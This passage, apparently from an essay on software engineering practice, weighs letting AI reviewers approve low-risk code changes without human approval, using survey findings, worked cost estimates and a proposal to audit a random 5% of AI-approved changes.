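Anthropic's Claude Code team already accepts some changes without human approval, and Cloudflare's AI reviewer can approve merge requests. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of its low-risk changes ship without human review. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, a person has to review their changes until the engineer's record improves.

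The argument for this is mostly that people's review time is more useful on risky changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.5% of routine changes and 5% of risky ones still contain a fault after the tests and the AI review, and that a human reviewer catches a quarter of these faults. If a routine change takes ten minutes to review and a risky one takes 30, people spend about 133 hours for each fault they catch in routine changes and 40 hours for each one in risky changes. The faults in risky changes would probably also have done more damage. Many of the routine reviews may also be formalities. One developer told Newman and colleagues that authors in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review".

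Someone still has to know which changes are low-risk, and in LeadDev's survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer attention. Size is a poor guide to risk. Anthropic gives the example of a one-line change that would have broken authentication. The type of change can mislead too, since a bug fix may look routine. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers had only about half the odds of catching a bug in a bug-fixing pull request as in one that added a feature, after adjusting for size and other differences. They suspect that the models check whether the fix works and miss what else it breaks.

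Honest mistakes in sorting may be tolerable. Suppose a classifier marks 900 of 1,000 changes as routine and nine of those are risky. At the fault rate above, fewer than one of the nine would contain a fault, and a human reviewer would probably have missed it anyway. This reasoning fails if the author is dishonest, because an author who wants to slip something through will make it look routine. Banks require a second person partly to prevent fraud, and letting a change through without a second person checking it gives up that protection. A team could keep the requirement for code that handles money, passwords or permissions and drop it for documentation.

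In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, human reviewers were better than AI reviewers at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, and worse at catching severe bugs. A team that stops reading routine changes might see no increase in failures for months while its code slowly gets harder to work with. The team would also lose some of its knowledge of the code. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% of respondents already said reviewing feels less like a chance to mentor colleagues than it used to.

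I think dropping human approval is reasonable where a mistake would be easy to notice and undo, provided the team keeps measuring what human reviewers would have caught. The simplest way is to have people review a random 5% of the changes that no longer need their approval, without first seeing the AI's verdict. If 2,000 routine changes go through in a month, that means 100 reviews, or about 17 hours at ten minutes each. With a true fault rate of 0.5%, reviewers would find nothing in most months, so the team would have to combine results over a year or more to get a useful estimate. But if they found serious faults in five of the first 100, the team would know within a month that it had dropped human approval for changes that still needed it.
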